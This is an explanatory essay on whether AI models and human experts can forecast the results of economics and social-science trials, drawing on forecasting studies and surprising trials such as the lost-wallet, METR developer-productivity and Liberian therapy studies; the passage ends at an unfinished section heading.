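# Can AI advisors anticipate counterintuitive empirical findings better than experts?

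## Forecasting a trial, and what makes a finding counterintuitive

Forecasting a trial means predicting the numerical result of an experiment before anyone knows it. Economists have always done this informally, since recommending a programme means guessing at its effect. Over the past decade, some have also begun to record predictions from academics, officials and members of the public and compare them with the results. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post unfinished studies for others to forecast, lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now make the same kind of forecast from similar study descriptions. How far anyone should rely on them depends a good deal on how well they predict results that hardly anybody expected.

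### A trial and a forecasting question

A randomized trial assigns people or places to a treatment by chance. With enough people or places, the treated and untreated groups will be alike on average in every other respect, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment. The average difference the treatment causes is called the treatment effect.

Yang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge, stigma, and HIV testing*, ran such a trial in Mozambique. They studied a programme that sends local workers to households with orphans or vulnerable children to explain how HIV spreads, discuss its stigma and refer people to a clinic for testing. They matched 76 communities in similar pairs and randomly chose one community in each pair to get the programme. Within those communities, they also randomly selected the households that the workers were to visit. They report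 the effect of being selected for a visit, whether or not the visit took place (economists call this an intention-to-treat effect).

In 2019, before analysing any outcomes, Yang and colleagues filed a public description of the design and the planned analysis. This is pre-registration, and its main purpose is to make it hard for researchers to pick whichever outcome looks best once they have the data. It also gives a forecaster something definite to forecast. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, turns registrations into questions for language models, and each question names the intervention, the treatment arm, the outcome, the sample, the time period and the unit, as far as the registration gives them. One of them asks for the effect of eight pooled arms of a pricing experiment on the probability that a visitor buys something at a shop,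 in percentage points. For the Mozambican trial a question might run:

> By how many percentage points (unit) will assignment to home visits (treatment) change the share of households reporting that a member had an HIV test in the past twelve months (outcome), among surveyed households in the 76 communities (population), in the 2019 survey (period), compared with households in communities without the programme?

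In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) asked 73 researchers and practitioners nearly this question before the result was known. Their average answer, the pooled forecast, was a rise of 11.36 points. The trial found a rise of 2.34 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The result above is for reported testing. After the survey, Yang and colleagues also gave households coupons that paid a small sum at the clinic after a test, and counted the coupons redeemed within fourteen days. Among households that received no further information or encouragement after the survey, the programme lowered testing on this measure by 10.5 percentage points, from a base of 26.3%. Across all households, including the many that had just received a short follow-up treatment that turned out to offset the damage, the drop was 2.1 points, again hard to distinguish from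 zero. The trial therefore gives three correct answers, +2, −2 and −10.5 points, depending on the outcome measured and the households included. Nobody could mark an answer to "does the programme raise HIV testing?" because the question specifies neither.

To compare effects measured in different units, such as percentage points of HIV testing and marks in a school exam, researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome, a measure of spread. For a yes-or-no outcome where a share p of people answer yes, the SD is √(p(1 − p)). In the Mozambican control communities, 65.2% of households reported a test, so the SD is about 48 points and the result of 2.34 points is about 0.05 SD. DellaVigna and colleagues put the pooled forecast at 0.23 SD. They cite an average effect of 0.12 SD across 635 results from development programmes, so the 73 forecasters expected an effect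 about twice that average.

### Measures of accuracy

A single miss of 0.18 SD shows little about a forecaster's skill. Researchers use several measures to compare forecasters over many trials, and different measures can rank different forecasters first.

| Measure | What it is | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely forecasts rise and fall with results; rank-order correlation uses only their order | 1 |
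| Share of correct directions | How often forecast and result have the same sign | 100% |
| Median absolute error | The middle gap, when all the gaps between forecast and result stand in order of size | 0 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | The average of the squared gaps, (1/n) Σ (forecast − result)² | 0 |
| Interval coverage | How often the result falls inside the range where the forecaster expected it with a stated probability | That probability, for example 80% |

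Suppose three treatments have effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 SD, and a forecaster predicts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The correlation between the forecasts and the effects is 1, and every direction is right. An official could use these forecasts to pick the best of the three treatments, but would overestimate its benefit by a factor of two when deciding whether it is worth its cost. The MSE is 0.0175, the same as for predicting zero for all three, because in both cases each error equals the size of the effect.

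In practice, too, forecasters can rank effects well while misjudging their size. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had 208 academics and several groups of non-experts forecast how hard people would work at a dull online task under fifteen different incentives. The pooled forecast of online workers had a rank-order correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics. But the online workers had much larger absolute errors, mostly because they misjudged how much effort people would put in overall. Across 66 projects with known results, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that the average human forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect but generally too large. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used language models to simulate the participants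 in three foreign-policy experiments. They report that the simulated participants got the directions of the effects right, and they argue that such samples can be informative even when the sizes are wrong.

An error of size at least shows up in the MSE. One big surprise can slip past nearly everything else. Take twenty trials, and a forecaster who misses nineteen of them by 0.02 SD each. The forecast for the twentieth is +0.10 SD and the result is −0.20. The median absolute error is 0.02, which is superb. If the other nineteen signs are right, so are 95% of the directions. If the forecaster gave 80% intervals and only the twentieth result fell outside, coverage is 95%, and a critic would complain that the intervals were too wide! Only the squared errors are lopsided:

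- nineteen small misses: 19 × 0.02² = 0.0076
- one large miss: 0.30² = 0.0900

The single miss makes up about 92% of the total squared error. Even the MSE, at roughly 0.005, does not reveal the problem, because a forecaster who missed all twenty trials by 0.07 SD would get the same score without being badly wrong on any of them. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a forecaster handles surprising results, and those trials have to be examined separately. However, choosing trials because the experts missed them biases any comparison against the experts.

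Real forecasts show a similar pattern. The newest model in Vivalt's study, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median absolute error of 0.053 SD, a mean absolute error of 0.098 and an MSE of 0.021. If every forecast had missed by the median amount, the MSE would have been about 0.003. Vivalt's breakdown by paper, which covers a larger sample and includes older models, shows that a few outlying papers account for the high MSE values. Some of the squared error also comes from the trials themselves. A trial measures its effect on a limited number of people, so its result differs from the true effect by chance, and even a correct forecast of the true effect would miss the result. Where the papers gave enough information to subtract this noise, Astra's MSE fell from 0.024 to 0.015.

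Vivalt also collected 80% prediction intervals, and for five of six models these contained between 75% and 83% of the results. That is good calibration on average, but the surprising results could all be among the fifth or so that fell outside the intervals. An interval around a pooled forecast measures how precisely the average forecast is estimated. DellaVigna and colleagues give one for Mozambique of 0.19 to 0.27 SD, based on 73 answers, which does not imply that any of the 73 respondents expected the result to fall within that range.

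### Counterintuitive to whom

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tests language models on 40 published policy findings and defines a finding as counterintuitive when it contradicts what an informed layperson would expect. In one case, daycare centres began to fine parents for late pickup and lateness increased, apparently because parents came to see the fine as a price and no longer felt obliged to be on time. The paper acknowledges that an expert may find such a result obvious. Lay expectations are also hard to judge. He sorted the cases alone, and the three annotators who checked the sorting reached only fair agreement (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect).

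A finding can also be counterintuitive because it contradicts a standard theory. Deterrence theory predicts that laws letting people carry concealed handguns will reduce violent crime, since attackers have more to fear. The research that He relies on found an increase, which some specialists still dispute. A finding that contradicts a theory may not surprise experts, because their expectations change over time as they learn of new results. An economist who has read the daycare study would hardly be surprised by a second one like it, even though it would still contradict the textbook prediction that people do less of what costs more.

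The third sense compares a result with the pooled forecast of experts, and it is the only one of the three that produces a number. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, point out that social science has no accepted measure of how surprising a result is, and that researchers suffer from hindsight bias, the feeling after the fact of having known it all along. Both are reasons to record forecasts before the results are known. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, propose comparing a result with the average expert prediction, where researchers usually compare it with zero. The self-reported testing result from Mozambique looks unremarkable when compared with zero, but it clearly contradicts the experts' forecast of 11.36 points. In the studies that Evans and colleagues gathered, results differed significantly from the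 forecast mean more often than from zero.

A pooled forecast depends on who is asked and how. DellaVigna and colleagues found that respondents whose answer slider ran to ±1 SD forecast 0.21 SD on average, while those whose slider stopped at ±0.5 SD forecast 0.12 SD. An average can also hide considerable disagreement. The 73 Mozambique forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.18 around their mean of 0.23, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, about one forecaster in six expected an effect as small as the real one. Expectations also differ between groups. Vivalt, in *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk about the prediction platform, described earlier work in which policymakers were fairly confident that programmes would work and researchers were fairly confident that they would not. If a programme had no effect, that would surprise the policymakers but match the researchers' expectations, so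 calling a finding "counterintuitive" is of little use without saying which group it would surprise.

A result can contradict any group's expectations by reversing the expected direction, by showing no effect where people expected one, or by showing an effect where they expected none. An experiment with "lost" wallets illustrates the last case, which is easy to overlook. Researchers handed wallets to strangers, varied the money inside and counted how many came back. Evans and colleagues report that economists predicted return rates of 69% for empty wallets, 69% for those with $13 and 66% for those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. Adding $13 raised returns by 18 points, where the economists had expected no change. They predicted the return rate for the $94 wallets exactly, but they expected it to be 3 points lower than the rate for empty wallets, and it was 27 points higher.

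The Mozambique trial is the example of a missing effect, though the true effect may not be zero. The margin of error on the self-reported result runs from about −2 to +7 points, which rules out the 11 points that the experts expected but leaves room for a modest benefit. The fall in coupon-recorded testing is a reversal of the hypothesis that Yang and colleagues had registered, but not of the 73 experts' forecast, which was for the self-reported outcome.

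An effect in the expected direction but half the forecast size fits none of these forms. Such a result is typical, because forecasters regularly overestimate effect sizes. If the gap is large enough, it counts as an expert miss, a result far from the pooled forecast, but nobody has to change their mind about the direction of the treatment's effect.

There are roughly three views on how well language models do this. Some researchers think that AI forecasts already match or beat those of experts, and Vivalt adds that decision-makers often have no trial to consult, so a model only has to improve on the human guess they would otherwise use. Others think that models repeat common expectations and so fail where a finding contradicts them. He's explanation is that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to reason with it against intuition. The third view is that surprising results have to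 be measured, because no forecaster, human or machine, can be relied on to predict them. Vivalt, who wants forecasts taken seriously, acknowledged in that same talk that economists run trials "because we know that sometimes we're wrong".

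## How well economists and other experts predict trial results

We can learn more from an expert's wrong forecast if experts are usually accurate; if they did no better than guessing, the miss would need no explanation. The evidence on their accuracy seems mixed. In one large online experiment, the pooled forecast of 208 academics came close to most of the results. In three sets of field trials, individual behavioural scientists were less accurate than a rule that predicts no effect for every treatment.

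### The key-pressing experiment

DellaVigna and Pope ran the online experiment in May 2015 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small jobs. Each participant received a dollar for alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, and scored a point for every a-b pair. DellaVigna and Pope randomly assigned the 9,861 participants to 18 groups of about 550, whose instructions differed in essentially one paragraph. Some groups earned a bonus for every 100 points, paid either within a day or some weeks later. In other groups, the bonus went to charity. Others had no bonus, but their instructions included comparisons with their peers that were meant to motivate them.

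The forecasters were mostly economists and psychologists who study decision-making. They saw the average scores of three groups (no bonus, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points) and predicted the average scores of the other 15. They could try the task themselves, and 44% opened the practice version. Five forecasters, drawn at random, would receive $1,000 minus 1/200 of their mean squared error. Under that formula, forecasters do best by reporting the scores they expect. DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the remaining results until the academics' forecasts were in.

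The experts' pooled forecast missed by 93 points on average, about 5% of the average score, and only one of its 15 misses exceeded 200 points. Its correlation with the results was 0.77, and it ranked the six treatments that offered participants no money for themselves in the correct order. Individual experts were much less accurate. Their average miss was 169 points, and their rank-order correlation with the results was around 0.4, compared with 0.83 for the pooled forecast. The pooled forecast was more accurate than 96% of them.

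The 5% figure makes the forecasters look somewhat more accurate than they were, because every group scored between about 1,200 and 2,300 points and no forecast was going to be off by a factor of two. An adviser has to predict the differences between treatments, and some of these were tiny. Bowen (2022) examined these differences in the same data in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*. Delaying a 1-cent bonus by two weeks lowered the average score by 25 points, from 2,029 to 2,004, whereas the economists had predicted a drop of 71.

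### What pooling removes

The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate overall than 96% of the individual experts. Its advantage was smaller on any single treatment, where 37% of experts, on average across the 15 treatments, came closer than the average forecast. But they were different experts each time. Someone who did well on the charity treatments was only slightly more likely than anyone else to do well on the delayed payments. The average forecast did better overall because it was reasonably close throughout.

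DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a small model, in which a forecast is the true score plus three errors. All forecasters share one error on a given treatment. A second belongs to the individual forecaster, who makes it on every treatment, for instance by expecting too little effort in general. The third is noise. If the forecasters have no general bias, the expected squared error of an average of N forecasts is:

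> shared variance + (personal variance + noise variance) / N

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. DellaVigna and Pope drew thousands of random groups from their 208 experts to see how fast the second term shrinks.

| Experts in the pool | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
| 208 | 93 |

Five experts already give nearly three quarters of the total gain. The formula also fits these numbers well. If the squared misses are treated as rough variances, the rows for 1 and 208 experts imply a shared part of about 8,550 and a remainder of about 20,000. The formula then predicts misses of 112 points for five experts and 98 for twenty. On this rough calculation, about 30% of each expert's squared error is common to all the experts, and asking more experts will not remove it.

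Experts also miss results because of errors they share. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that shared error may come from a common misreading of the literature or the setting, or from an unusual experimental result. They estimate that academics had more shared error than students and online workers did, and less of the other two kinds of error, which is roughly what one would expect from people who have read the same papers. Pooling many economists' forecasts removes individual blunders but does little to correct an error made by the whole profession.

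### Credentials and track records

Most people who need a forecast cannot poll twenty economists, and DellaVigna and Pope found that none of the obvious criteria for choosing one identified better forecasters. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. The least-cited third of the experts were more accurate than the other two thirds, and 147 economics PhD students did at least as well as the academics. Field made little difference. Experts who had written a paper on the subject of a treatment did not forecast its result any better, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than 8 points. Experts who had used Mechanical Turk in their own research were not more accurate either.

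The experts had not expected this. They predicted that the 15 most-cited among them would do better than the rest, and that PhD students would do worse. But they correctly predicted that they would get, on average, about 6 of the 15 scores right to within 100 points.

Past accuracy was a better guide, even when based on a single forecast. One of the 15 treatments paid 4 cents per 100 points. The forecasters already knew the scores at 1 and 10 cents, so with care they could roughly estimate the score at 4. Online workers who forecast it well also did much better on the other 14 treatments. DellaVigna and Pope used this forecast, together with effort and confidence, to predict who would be accurate, and tested the rule on people whose data they had not used to fit it. The pooled forecasts of the top fifth of online workers by this rule missed by 73 points, versus 95 for the academics in the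 same comparison. DellaVigna and Pope call forecasters selected this way superforecasters, a term from an earlier project on national security questions. They found hardly any among the academics, whose accuracy varied less.

### A hundred projects on a public platform

Key-pressing is a narrow test. DellaVigna and Vivalt study a much wider range of topics, with 53,298 forecasts for the first 100 projects that researchers put on the Social Science Prediction Platform, between 2020 and 2024. There were more than 4,700 forecasters, according to the platform, and Vivalt (2025) counts 1,482 key questions. The projects open for forecasts in 2024 included a financial-education campaign on Italian television and a programme of cash and psychosocial training for refugees in Kenya.

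Forecasts on the platform were informative on average but too high. As in the key-pressing experiment, expertise in the field did not increase accuracy. Academics did better than non-academics, but only "slightly", according to the original abstract. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well, and they again identified a group of superforecasters.

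A paid panel, which began with more than 90 academic researchers, now takes most of the surveys on the platform and is more accurate than other users. Practice alone does not seem to explain this, since repeat users outside the panel showed no such advantage. The panel may do better because it is paid or because it attracts people who are good at forecasting, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

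Students and online workers who expected to forecast the key-pressing experiment well were more accurate, and academics showed a weak relationship in the same direction, but on the platform, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Vivalt notes that most of the literature finds otherwise. Because the platform follows the same people from one study to the next, she and DellaVigna could trace the result to overconfident forecasters. An official choosing between two advisers would therefore do better to ask about their past predictions than about their confidence.

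The revised version of the paper, which Vivalt dates to April 2026, also shows how to improve the forecasts: give more weight to accurate forecasters and shrink the result. To shrink a forecast is to pull it towards a benchmark, such as the average effect of similar trials:

> adjusted forecast = benchmark + w × (forecast − benchmark), with w between 0 and 1

Experts forecast an effect of 0.23 SD for the Mozambican HIV programme, while the average effect of development programmes was 0.12 SD. Weighting the two equally (w = 0.5) gives an adjusted forecast of 0.175 SD, which is closer to the trial's result of 0.05 SD but still far too high. Shrinking forecasts toward the average corrects for experts' usual optimism, but it leaves most of a large error in place.

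DellaVigna and Vivalt propose using the adjusted forecasts to design experiments. A trial needs enough participants to have a good chance of detecting the programme's effect, and the number required is inversely proportional to the square of that effect. Researchers who expect twice the true effect will therefore recruit about a quarter of the people they need. They may then miss the effect and wrongly conclude that the programme does not work.

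### Nudges in the field

Behavioural scientists have been far too optimistic about nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation words, times or presents something, without changing the rules or the price. Bowen collected forecasts by 640 behavioural scientists in five studies, three of them on nudges outside the laboratory. Two of those three were megastudies, large trials that test many treatments at once on the same outcome. In one, 90 practitioners from behavioural-science companies forecast the effects of 53 nudges on members of the 24 Hour Fitness gym chain. In the other, 24 professors and graduate students forecast the effects of 22 variants of text messages about flu vaccination sent to Walmart customers. The third study covered 126 trials by two large American nudge units, teams that test such changes for government. Its 237 forecasters came from universities, government,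 non-profits and nudge units, and each forecast the results of 14 trials.

| Trials | Average forecast | Average result | Forecast ÷ result | MSE, individual experts | MSE, always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym nudges | +2.5 visits a week | +0.17 | 15 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Flu messages | +4.5 points | +2.1 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Nudge-unit trials | +4.98 points | +1.61 | 3.1 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

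The practitioners expected the average nudge to produce five extra gym visits every two weeks, but it produced one every six weeks. They significantly overestimated the effects of all 53 treatments. In each of the three studies, always predicting zero effect was far more accurate than the individual experts' forecasts.

These scores are for individual forecasters. Averaging their forecasts would have improved the scores, greatly in the flu and nudge-unit trials, but probably not enough to beat a prediction of zero. An average keeps any bias the forecasters share, so its MSE cannot be lower than the square of that bias. Bowen estimates the average bias at 2.32 visits for the gym, 2.41 points for the flu messages and 3.37 points for the nudge units. The squares are 5.4, 5.8 and 11.4, all higher than the score for predicting zero. The margin for the flu messages is thin and the estimate of the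 bias is imprecise, so an averaged forecast might have beaten zero there.

Bowen's scores don't measure whether the experts could pick out the better nudges. If someone ranks every nudge perfectly but always predicts k times its true effect, their squared error on each nudge is (k − 1)² times the squared effect. Predicting zero gives an error equal to the squared effect. The two errors are the same when k is 2, as in the earlier example of the forecaster who doubled everything, and above 2 the forecaster does worse than predicting zero. The average forecast was more than twice the average result in all three studies, so the experts would have done worse than predicting zero however well they had ranked the nudges.

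The exaggeration varies too much between forecasts to correct with a single factor. Multiplying the nudge-unit forecasts by 0.32 brings their average into line with the results, but the same factor would cut the gym forecast to 0.8 visits a week, still nearly five times too high, and the flu forecast to about 1.5 points, which is too low. Scaling forecasts down works only with a benchmark from similar trials, and for a new kind of programme there may be none.

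Bowen suggests that behavioural scientists overestimate nudges so much because forecasters who read a description of a treatment think about the treatment, and hardly about the work schedules, weather and moods that decide whether someone goes to the gym over the next four weeks. The way researchers put the question seems to matter less. DellaVigna and colleagues varied the units, the reference values and whether people typed their answer or moved a slider, and forecasts changed little, although the slider's range did affect them. Experience of running trials may help a little. In the nudge-unit data, people who had run more than five such trials overestimated effects by 2.2 points, and those who had run none by about 3.6. This difference could be due to chance, and the more experienced group's forecasts were still more than double the average result.

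The key-pressing experts had an easier job. They were given three of the scores, which showed how hard people work at the task and how much more they do for money, and they could try the task themselves. The treatment effects were also often large. Even so, the experts overestimated the psychological effects by 67 points on average. Because scores were about 2,000, an overestimate of that size has little effect on a measure like "5% of the average score". The same forecasts would have looked much less accurate if the outcome had been the effect itself, as it is in the gym and vaccination trials.

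### Rules of thumb and rankings

Bowen also found a simple rule for predicting scores on the key-pressing task. It draws straight lines through the three scores that the experts had seen and predicts each remaining score from the expected payment alone, ignoring delays, framing and comparisons with other people. For the bonus delayed by two weeks, the rule predicts no drop and is wrong by 25 points, while the economists predicted a drop of 71 and were wrong by 46. Over all 15 treatments, individual economists had an MSE of 49,884. The rule's MSE was 49,865 if it assumed that people would do nothing extra for a charity, and 34,639 if it assumed that they would work as hard for the charity as for themselves. Neither difference from the economists is statistically significant, but people trained in behavioural economics should presumably predict better than this rule.

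This time a pool probably does win. An MSE of 34,639 is equivalent to missing every treatment by about 186 points. The pool of 208 experts missed by 93 points on average and by more than 200 only once, so its MSE should be well below that. DellaVigna and Pope mainly praise the pooled forecast, while Bowen concludes that individual experts do no better than simple rules, so both claims hold for this experiment.

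In the last of Bowen's studies, 76 psychologists estimated the probability that each of 44 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiment. Their average estimate was 54%, but about 32% of the findings held up. Bowen scored each answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the finding held up, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The psychologists scored 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Yet pooled forecasts do contain information about which studies will replicate. Evans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between average survey forecasts and whether a study replicated, and of 0.54 for prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose price serves as the group's probability. Someone who could afford to repeat only ten of forty studies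 could use such forecasts to choose which ten, but should not take the probabilities at face value.

Choosing between two policies also means ranking them, and forecasts across many studies have done this less well than the key-pressing experiment suggests. Evans and colleagues gathered 104 papers with more than 3,000 forecast outcomes. They took pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome and checked how often the forecasts favoured the one that turned out better. They tried six ways of combining the forecasts, including the mean, the median, the most optimistic forecast and the share of forecasters who preferred each policy. Only some of the six did better than chance. This may be partly because many of the pairs had nearly the same effect, so chance largely decided which policy looked better in a trial. Some of the key-pressing scores were close together too, but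 each came from about 550 people, so chance mattered less.

How hard it is for an AI to outperform human forecasters depends a great deal on which humans it is compared with. In nudge trials, beating the average individual expert on squared error is not much of an achievement, because always predicting zero effect does so too. A pool of twenty experts is harder to beat, and a pool of people with good records, with their forecasts shrunk towards the results of similar trials, is harder still. But an official who needs an answer quickly will usually have one adviser and no pool, so the individual expert is the realistic comparison.

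### New evidence and old expectations

A group of political scientists tested how well experts revise their forecasts. In Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province of Pakistan, legislators recorded telephone messages for their constituents. Some calls included a question that people could answer on the keypad, and a later call either told them what the legislator had done in response or only thanked them. The researchers studied whether the calls changed people's opinions of the legislator and the government, and whether they made people more likely to hold the legislator to account. Neither a pilot with 1,200 households nor the full trial found an effect.

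Before learning the results, 280 experts forecast them. More than half were university faculty, and most of the others were graduate students or research staff. Their average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects. These multiples exaggerate the errors, because even a small forecast is many times a result near zero. Their forecasts of how people would use the telephone are easier to judge. They expected just over half of households to pick up, and just over half of those to answer the question. The first forecast was about 25 percentage points too low, and the second was about 25 points too high.

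The researchers told some of the experts at the start that a pilot had taken place, but not how it had gone, and this made no difference to their forecasts. Later they showed everyone the pilot's null results and asked for a revised forecast. People who said they were unfamiliar with the subject lowered their forecasts as the researchers had expected, but those who considered themselves experts in it did not.

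The experts who kept their predictions despite the failed pilot had some justification. They might have assumed that nobody would pay for a full trial without first fixing the design, and a pilot in one legislator's constituency is weak evidence about a province. The full trial also found no effect, but if it had found one, keeping those predictions would have looked like good judgement. A single trial cannot show how often a full trial finds an effect after a failed pilot.

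## Trials whose results surprised the experts

Stories about experts' blind spots deserve some suspicion because of hindsight bias. In the studies below, researchers collected forecasts from people who had not seen the results, so we know what the experts expected. The surveys seldom asked for their reasons, but we can usually check what the experts knew at the time and whether any of it pointed towards the result.

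### Lost wallets

For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that somebody must have lost the wallet in the street, then left in a hurry. The wallet was a transparent card case, so the employee could see a key, a shopping list, the owner's business cards and either no money or the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, some wallets held $94.15. The researchers counted a wallet as returned if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

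Putting money in the wallets raised the share that employees reported from 40% to 51% across all the countries. The share rose in 38 of the 40 countries, and no country showed a statistically significant fall. In the three countries where a larger sum was also tested, employees reported 46% of the empty wallets, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger sum.

Cohn and colleagues asked 279 academic economists to forecast only the American rates. The economists' average forecasts were almost flat (69%, 69% and 66%), while the actual rates rose from 39% to 57% and 66%. About half (49%) expected returns to fall as the money increased, and 29% correctly expected them to rise. A sample of 299 members of the public did worse, predicting 73%, 65% and 55%, and only 18% of them expected a rise.

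Standard economic theory wrongly predicts that people are less likely to return a lost wallet when it holds more money, because a finder who cares only about money has more reason to keep it. Adding some concern for the owner does not change this prediction, since most models assume that people care more about themselves. A rival theory from psychology held that people cheat only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest, but it did not predict whether a larger sum would strengthen or weaken that restraint. An economist who knew this literature well could not have derived the result from it.

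Cohn and colleagues favor the explanation that keeping a fuller wallet feels more like theft. They fitted it to the data afterwards, but also tested it in separate surveys, where people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Concern for the owner mattered too, since employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is worthless to the finder. Fear of getting caught seems not to have mattered, because security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference.

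When the researchers questioned members of the public about their forecasts, they found that these people had given little weight to the feeling of being a thief. The economists may have made the same mistake, but the researchers did not question them. In a University of Zurich news release, Cohn blames a mistaken belief that other people are selfish. That would explain the forecast that money would not help, but not the forecast for empty wallets. The economists expected people to return 69% of those, 30 percentage points more than they did, so the economists were far too optimistic about people with nothing to gain. They may have overlooked the bother of writing to a stranger about an empty wallet.

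### Programmers and AI tools

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025 to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

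Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Beforehand, 34 economists had predicted on average that the tasks would take 39% less time, and 54 machine-learning experts had predicted 38% less. None of the machine-learning experts forecast a slowdown, though at least one economist expected tasks to take 82% longer. The developers predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%.

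The experts had read a detailed description of the projects and the developers. They also knew, or could have known, the earlier studies, nearly all of which had found that AI helped. In two experiments, programmers finished set exercises 56% and 21% faster with AI, and field studies found increases of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code. A forecast of 38% falls within that range. But one of the exercises was to write a very basic web server, which models had probably seen many times in training, and more lines of code do not always mean that more work got done. Other studies had found that AI mainly helps less experienced workers. All of this was available before the trial and gave reason to expect a smaller benefit from AI, though hardly a slowdown.

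Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes after seeing the result and found some evidence for five of them, though they treat these explanations as speculative. For example, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The developers were fairly good at judging where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. Like the forecasters in the key-pressing experiment, they were better at ranking cases than at judging the overall effect.

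METR's later evidence suggests that AI speeds developers up, though none of it cleanly repeats the original comparison. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the developers were keeping tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI was likely saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before.

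In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The developers in the first trial were wrong about their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, so such reports are weak evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better-controlled pilot, in which participants were randomly assigned an AI model and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it measures improvement between models rather than the total speedup from AI. Faster coding does not translate fully into more software. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) that AI agents raised coding productivity but lengthened code reviews.

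The experts were wrong about the tools and developers of spring 2025, though a saving of 38% may well be realistic by now. A forecast about a fast-changing technology can look better or worse depending on which year's evidence it is compared with.

### Therapy in Liberia

The experts in this case were too pessimistic. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed 999 men involved in crime and violence in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. A local non-profit recruited the men, and public lotteries determined whether they received eight weeks of group therapy, $200 in cash, both or neither. The therapy taught participants to notice and control their habitual reactions, especially anger, and to see themselves as ordinary members of society. Most of the facilitators had been criminals or members of armed groups.

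The main outcome was an index of seven kinds of antisocial behaviour and attitudes, including theft, drug selling and carrying a weapon. One month after the programme, therapy alone had lowered the index by 0.25 SD. After a year, the effect had shrunk to 0.08 SD and was hard to distinguish from zero. Among men who had also received cash, the reduction was still 0.25 SD after a year, even though most of the small businesses they had started with the money had failed.

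Before the ten-year results, Blattman and colleagues sent a survey to 88 scholars who had cited the one-year results, and 30 answered. Almost all expected neither therapy nor cash alone to have any effect after ten years. On average, they forecast that the combination would have about a third of its one-year effect, or roughly 0.08 SD. The researchers expected much the same. But therapy alone lowered the index by 0.20 SD, and therapy with cash lowered it by 0.245 SD. The estimate for cash alone was small and indistinguishable from zero, as the scholars had predicted. Nearly all the benefit came from the quarter of the men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start.

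The scholars had good reasons to expect the effect to fade. It had apparently faded within a year in Monrovia, and a similar programme in Chicago schools had roughly halved arrests while it lasted but had little effect afterwards. However, they may have trusted the one-year estimate for therapy too much. Its margin of error, available before the ten-year results, ran from a reduction of about 0.27 SD to an increase of about 0.10 SD, so the effect may never have faded by much.

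The men reported all the outcomes themselves, and those who had therapy may have learned what to say. After the one-year survey, a Liberian researcher spent several days with each of 240 of the men, gaining their trust and asking again about sensitive matters such as stealing. The men admitted to slightly more than they had in the survey, but those who had therapy were not significantly more likely to have hidden something. This check came nine years before the final survey, so it is only partly reassuring.

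### An abortion ruling

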